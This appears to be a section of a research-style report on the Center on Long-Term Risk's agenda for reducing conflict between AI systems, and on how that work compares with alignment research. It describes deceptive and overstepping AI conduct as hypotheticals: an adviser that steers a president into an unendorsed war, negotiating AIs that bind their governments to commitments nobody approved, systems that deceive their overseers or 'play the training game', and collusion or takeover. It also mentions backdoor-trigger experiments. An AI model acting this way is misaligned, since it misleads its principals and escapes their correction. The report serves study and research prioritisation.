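In their 2022 series, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked when technical work on these problems would make any difference. If capable AI systems would avoid costly conflict without help, for instance, much of the work would be unnecessary. The series' posts on capability and alignment set out conditions under which the work could help. The list of causes of conflict used earlier in this report also comes from the series.

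The group then turned from bargaining in general to the traits that make an AI system dangerous in a conflict. After the 2023 post on spite, *Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor, 2024) proposed identifying and measuring "s-risk-conducive properties". These include tendencies to make large threats, escalate or punish too harshly; a lack of skill at finding deals; and preferences such as spite and a taste for risk. Taylor left tests of dangerous capabilities to other organisations, which were already developing such tests.

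Nobody could simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems closely enough to check whether a measurement predicted how they would behave in one. Taylor therefore proposed checking whether different tests of the same trait agreed, whether the results survived small changes in wording, and whether they predicted what a model did in new settings. Researchers also had to distinguish excessive punishment from reasonable enforcement of norms. One project trained models to be spiteful in simple games to see whether the spite spread to other settings. Another used models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, and tested whether ordinary training without the trigger could make that behaviour less harmful.

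Taylor doubted that findings about 2024 models would carry over to much more advanced ones, and valued the agenda more for the skills it would give researchers. Taylor also thought it "pretty likely" that the group would make a major change of direction within a few years, and it did so within about a year. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* explain that many promising technical measures would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community. The group therefore wanted to become known to them for one line of empirical work. It considered studying how models acquire personas, how several models behave in long interactions, and how to get AI to help with strategy research.

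The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to work on personas. The experiments on emergent misalignment soon attracted follow-up work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave the group the kind of connection it had wanted. According to the group's review of 2025, Clifton stepped down as executive director that January, and Taylor, who had become research director, left in August.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives another reason in its 2026 persona agenda. No particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so the group can't easily work backwards from one to the research that would prevent it. It looks instead for findings that would be useful in many scenarios. The agenda on safe Pareto improvements rests on a similar preference for robust measures, since these improvements don't require the parties to agree on what is fair or to lower their demands. At a workshop in February 2026, outside researchers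 advised the group to clarify its concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and the group included both ideas in the agenda it published in April.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now labels the 2024 agenda "Superseded" but says that the 2020 one remains influential, especially on safe Pareto improvements. Even so, malevolence, which the 2020 agenda left to other projects, is now the main subject of the group's experiments, and the argument from threats mostly supports the theoretical work on bargaining. That work is small in scale, and the group reported in its summer 2026 update that a lack of staff was holding it back. Of the eight research fellows who started that June, six were working on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements.

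## Reducing AI conflict compared with solving alignment

Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. If developers achieve this, work on conflict may be redundant, since such a system should not start wars that its principal would hate. If they fail, a misaligned system may take over, and there may be nothing left to protect by preventing conflict.

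Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni answered both objections in their 2022 series for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They argued that technical work on conflict makes a difference only if capable AI systems would not avoid costly conflict on their own, a question covered in the section on capable systems. In addition, either intent alignment must not be enough to prevent the conflicts that principals would reject, or developers must be able to make even a misaligned system less likely to fight.

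### Conflicts that no principal would endorse

The series focuses on unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that none of the principals would have endorsed, with enough reflection, when they deployed their systems.

Suppose a president deploys an AI adviser in January to summarise her intelligence reports. Over the year, its summaries gradually persuade her that a neighbouring country is planning a war, although it isn't, and in December she approves an attack. She endorses the attack at the time, but she would have rejected it in January if she had thought it through, so the conflict counts as unendorsed.

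The definition excludes wars that a principal knowingly starts, even if the other side's ruler would have done anything to avoid them. Preventing those wars remains a political problem.

### An obedient AI with a rash commitment

Intent-aligned systems can end up in a conflict their principals do not endorse only if the systems lack some ability they need to cooperate or misunderstand what their principals want. Even then, the conflict happens only if asking the principals fails to prevent it.

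Suppose two governments each use an obedient AI to negotiate over a chip factory. The AIs enter the commitment race described earlier, and within minutes each binds itself to demand 60% of the output and to launch a cyberattack if the other side refuses. Both AIs are trying to serve their governments, but neither government would have approved these commitments.

The governments could order their AIs to always ask first, but asking takes time. In the earlier game of Chicken, an AI that waits while its rival commits gets 0.4, compared with 0.5 from an even split. If both AIs rush, each gets 0.1. A government that fears its rival won't wait therefore has some reason to drop the rule.

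Consultation can fail in other ways. Developers may settle early on a design that leaves an AI unable to prove its intentions to other systems, so that no good option remains by the time anyone is consulted. An AI may unintentionally change the views of the people it consults, as the president's adviser did. A catastrophe may leave the overseers unable to correct a system that has misunderstood them.

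Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni write that an AI could misunderstand how bad its principal thinks a particular conflict would be, or how its principal wants to reason about difficult bargaining problems. For example, an AI that learns from human negotiators, who tend to assume that the other side's gain is their own loss, might conclude that its principal wants the rival to lose. And most people have never considered whether to refuse a blackmailer who can predict their response, so they may have no settled view for an AI to learn.

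The main objection is that aligned and capable AI advisers could work all this out, probably much faster than people can today. The series largely accepts this and recommends studying how to use such advisers to avoid conflict, while giving less priority to questions that can wait for them. The guidance for overseers mentioned earlier might also include keeping their systems from some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about superintelligences far away in space.

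If alignment succeeds, the case for working on conflict now therefore depends mostly on the early period described in the last two sections, when AI systems might make binding commitments before they can give good advice about them. If they gain both abilities together, this period will be short and early research will add little. The break-ins by autonomous agents and the poor reasoning about safe Pareto improvements give some reason to expect that the ability to make commitments will come first.

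### A misaligned AI that is not spiteful

If alignment fails, developers probably can't control the details of how a system bargains, because they don't know what it wants. They may still be able to influence broad traits such as spite.

Suppose two AI systems guard separate vaults and report on them to human overseers, who repeatedly keep the system whose reports they rate higher. The overseers can't tell whether a system is learning to be truthful or only to seem truthful, but they can predict that choosing between the systems this way will reward each one for making the other's reports look bad. Judging each system separately would remove that reward, even if both systems still ended up deceiving the overseers.

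The series compares this with human evolution. An observer would have struggled to predict which stand-ins for reproductive success people would come to value, but could have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another, because their ancestors depended on one another and also competed.

The argument applies only to goals that a system acquires before it starts "playing the training game", which means behaving well in training because it understands that it is being trained. After that, its behaviour no longer reveals its goals, and rewards influence them less. A grudge against one rival in training may also not become spite towards everyone. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think it is more likely to spread if the system trains in several competitive settings, because a general rule of thwarting whoever it faces is simpler than a separate grudge for each setting.

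Making a misaligned AI system less spiteful may not reduce the harm it does. If the system kills everyone, meets no rival and fills space with machines that feel nothing, its spite will not add to the harm. Reducing spite helps only if another power survives for the system to fight or threaten, or if the system would otherwise hurt beings for its own satisfaction. The case for trying to reduce conflict involving misaligned systems therefore rests largely on the risk of astronomical suffering.

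### Work that could backfire

In DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), an intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would be good. It has implementation robustness if it would change the target that way without side effects that outweigh the benefit. For example, digging a well to provide clean drinking water has outcome robustness, but it lacks implementation robustness if the well brings up arsenic.

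Reducing costly conflict between AI systems seems good on most moral views, but doing it well is difficult. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni note that AI systems that are better at cooperating might also be better at colluding against people, and two misaligned systems that would otherwise have fought might divide the world between them.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic conflict is 5%, and that a research programme makes AI commitments more credible. If AI systems also adopt fallbacks for when their demands clash, the chance falls to 4%. If they don't, it rises to 7%, because more of them commit to threats. The programme reduces the risk only if the probability that AI systems adopt the fallbacks is above two-thirds. Someone who thinks this probability could be anywhere from 50% to 80% can't say whether the programme helps.

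The same doubt applies to alignment work. According to DiGiovanni, safety research could make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk that AI disempowers people, or it could increase the risk of extinction from other causes, such as a great-power war with new weapons. DiGiovanni also argues that it is unclear whether space colonised by people would be better than space colonised by a misaligned AI. This view follows from how varied both kinds of future could be, though many readers will find it extreme.

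The Center on Long-Term Risk calls safe Pareto improvements an "unusually robust" approach to catastrophic conflict, partly because they leave every party at least as well off. But only the parties to the bargain have that guarantee. If two misaligned AIs use a safe Pareto improvement to avoid a war that would have destroyed them both, the people they rule may be worse off than if the war had happened.

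### Cluelessness

Cluelessness, the difficulty of telling whether an action will help or harm in the distant future, affects work on both AI conflict and alignment. Researchers on AI conflict have raised this problem themselves. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) has four authors, three of whom worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The paper adapts an example from Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), in which a donor chooses between a charity that provides mosquito nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets do a child 10 units of good and a wish does 1. The distant future is worth −100 if humanity exhausts its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of exhaustion is 30% if the donor pays for a wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets, because saving lives may increase the population.

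The wish is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6 in total, and the nets are worth between −60 and 15. The donor can't rank them, although the nets are clearly better for the children involved. Under the rule that Kollin and colleagues think suits an impartial altruist here, an option is permissible unless another is at least as good on every reasonable estimate and better on some. Both donations are therefore permissible. This kind of cluelessness doesn't show that conflict work is a mistake, but it means we can't claim that an impartial altruist ought to do it.

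One reply, similar to DiGiovanni's proposal in the last section, is to focus on events whose effects are predictable because they last, such as extinction or the rise of a benevolent superintelligence. Kollin and colleagues answer that even if we know which of these events would be good, we don't know how our actions affect their chances. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for instance, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. There are probably also possible futures that nobody has thought of, and no principled way to assign them probabilities.

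The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are more confident. They don't think any reasonable estimate would put the benefit of work on AI risk as low as one life saved per $100,000. Kollin and colleagues consider this confidence unjustified. Greaves and MacAskill's point bears more on how much good the work does than on the objection that it might do harm.

Kollin and colleagues propose setting such effects aside, which they call bracketing, and this would lead the donor to buy nets. They consider a bottom-up version, which drops every individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, and a top-down version, which looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear.

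The two versions can give different verdicts. Suppose a policy makes one person worse off by 1 unit. One of two other people gains 10 and the other loses 8, but nobody knows which is which. Either way, the three are better off by 1 in total. Under the bottom-up version we ignore the other two people and reject the policy, whereas under the top-down version we accept it. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason, but Impartial Partially (2026) defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues argue that this is less harmful than it looks.

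This case for helping people in the near term is stronger against the arguments about AI civilisations that meet in space than against work on dangers that could arrive within years. A takeover or an AI-driven war could kill the people who now sleep under the bed nets, so a donor can't dismiss either as a distant effect. The donor would still need good reason to think that a particular project makes such a disaster less likely.

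### Which problem deserves the next dollar

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni say that disagreements about priorities are mostly quantitative, but they don't estimate the quantities involved. They assume that expected losses from AI conflict are large enough to matter, and accept that alignment research might be the better way to reduce even those losses. The figures below are therefore only illustrative. They show how much is at stake in each problem, counting the loss from an AI takeover as 1.

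| Assumptions | Expected loss from takeover | Expected loss from conflict | Takeover loss divided by conflict loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover is 30% likely; without one, there is a 3% chance of a conflict half as bad | 0.30 | 0.0105 | 29 |
| The same, but aligned advisers prevent nine in ten of these conflicts | 0.30 | 0.00105 | 286 |
| As in the first row, but takeover is 5% likely | 0.05 | 0.014 | 3.5 |
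| As in the first row, but conflict is on average 20 times as bad as takeover | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.7 |

Someone who expects a takeover unless alignment improves will therefore usually put alignment first. The last row is for someone who thinks conflict could lead AIs to carry out threats that cause vast suffering, and who gives that suffering great weight.

For such a person, takeover may not be the worse outcome. MichaelStJules (2021) points out in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* that an AI that wipes out humanity might cause no astronomical suffering if it has no use for conscious beings and nobody who cares about suffering is left to threaten. Saving humanity would leave people who care about suffering as possible targets for threats. But a misaligned AI might create suffering for its own purposes, for example in simulations it runs to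 gain information, so it is uncertain which future would contain more suffering.

Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may have little idea whether the long-term future will be good on balance, and that a strong form of this ignorance makes preventing extinction less cost-effective than some global health charities. Such ignorance would also weaken the case for preventing conflicts that only waste resources, but not the case for preventing those that cause suffering.

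A person unsure how to weigh extinction against suffering might fund both alignment work and work on reducing AI conflict. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* argues that a portfolio can be better than doing nothing on every plausible view even if no single part of it is. Suppose alignment work does 10 units of good on extinction and 1 of harm on suffering, while conflict work does 10 units of good on suffering and 1 of harm on extinction. If suffering might matter anywhere from a twentieth as much as extinction to twenty times as much, either kind of work alone could be harmful overall, but equal amounts of both do good at any weight.

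A dollar can do more good on a smaller problem if that problem is more neglected. If each doubling of spending on a problem removes about the same share of it, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to the problem's size divided by current spending on it. In the first row, the next dollar would do more good in conflict work if alignment already received more than 29 times as much money. The series calls conflict work neglected but gives no budgets. The Center on Long-Term Risk's staffing, described in the last section, suggests that the theory of bargaining, at least, is a very small field, while leading AI companies have their own alignment researchers.

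This calculation assumes that both problems are equally tractable, which is doubtful. Bargaining theory has produced theorems whose assumptions no existing system meets, and nobody has measured spite in current models well enough to know whether a remedy works. Alignment researchers can at least test many of their methods on deployed models, though the results may not carry over to more capable systems.

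The two fields also overlap. An AI that picks up spite its developers didn't want is misaligned, and a better way to find and remove unwanted traits would help with both alignment and conflict. Most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments now deal with such traits, so their funding is hard to assign to one field, and the experiments are less neglected than the theoretical work.
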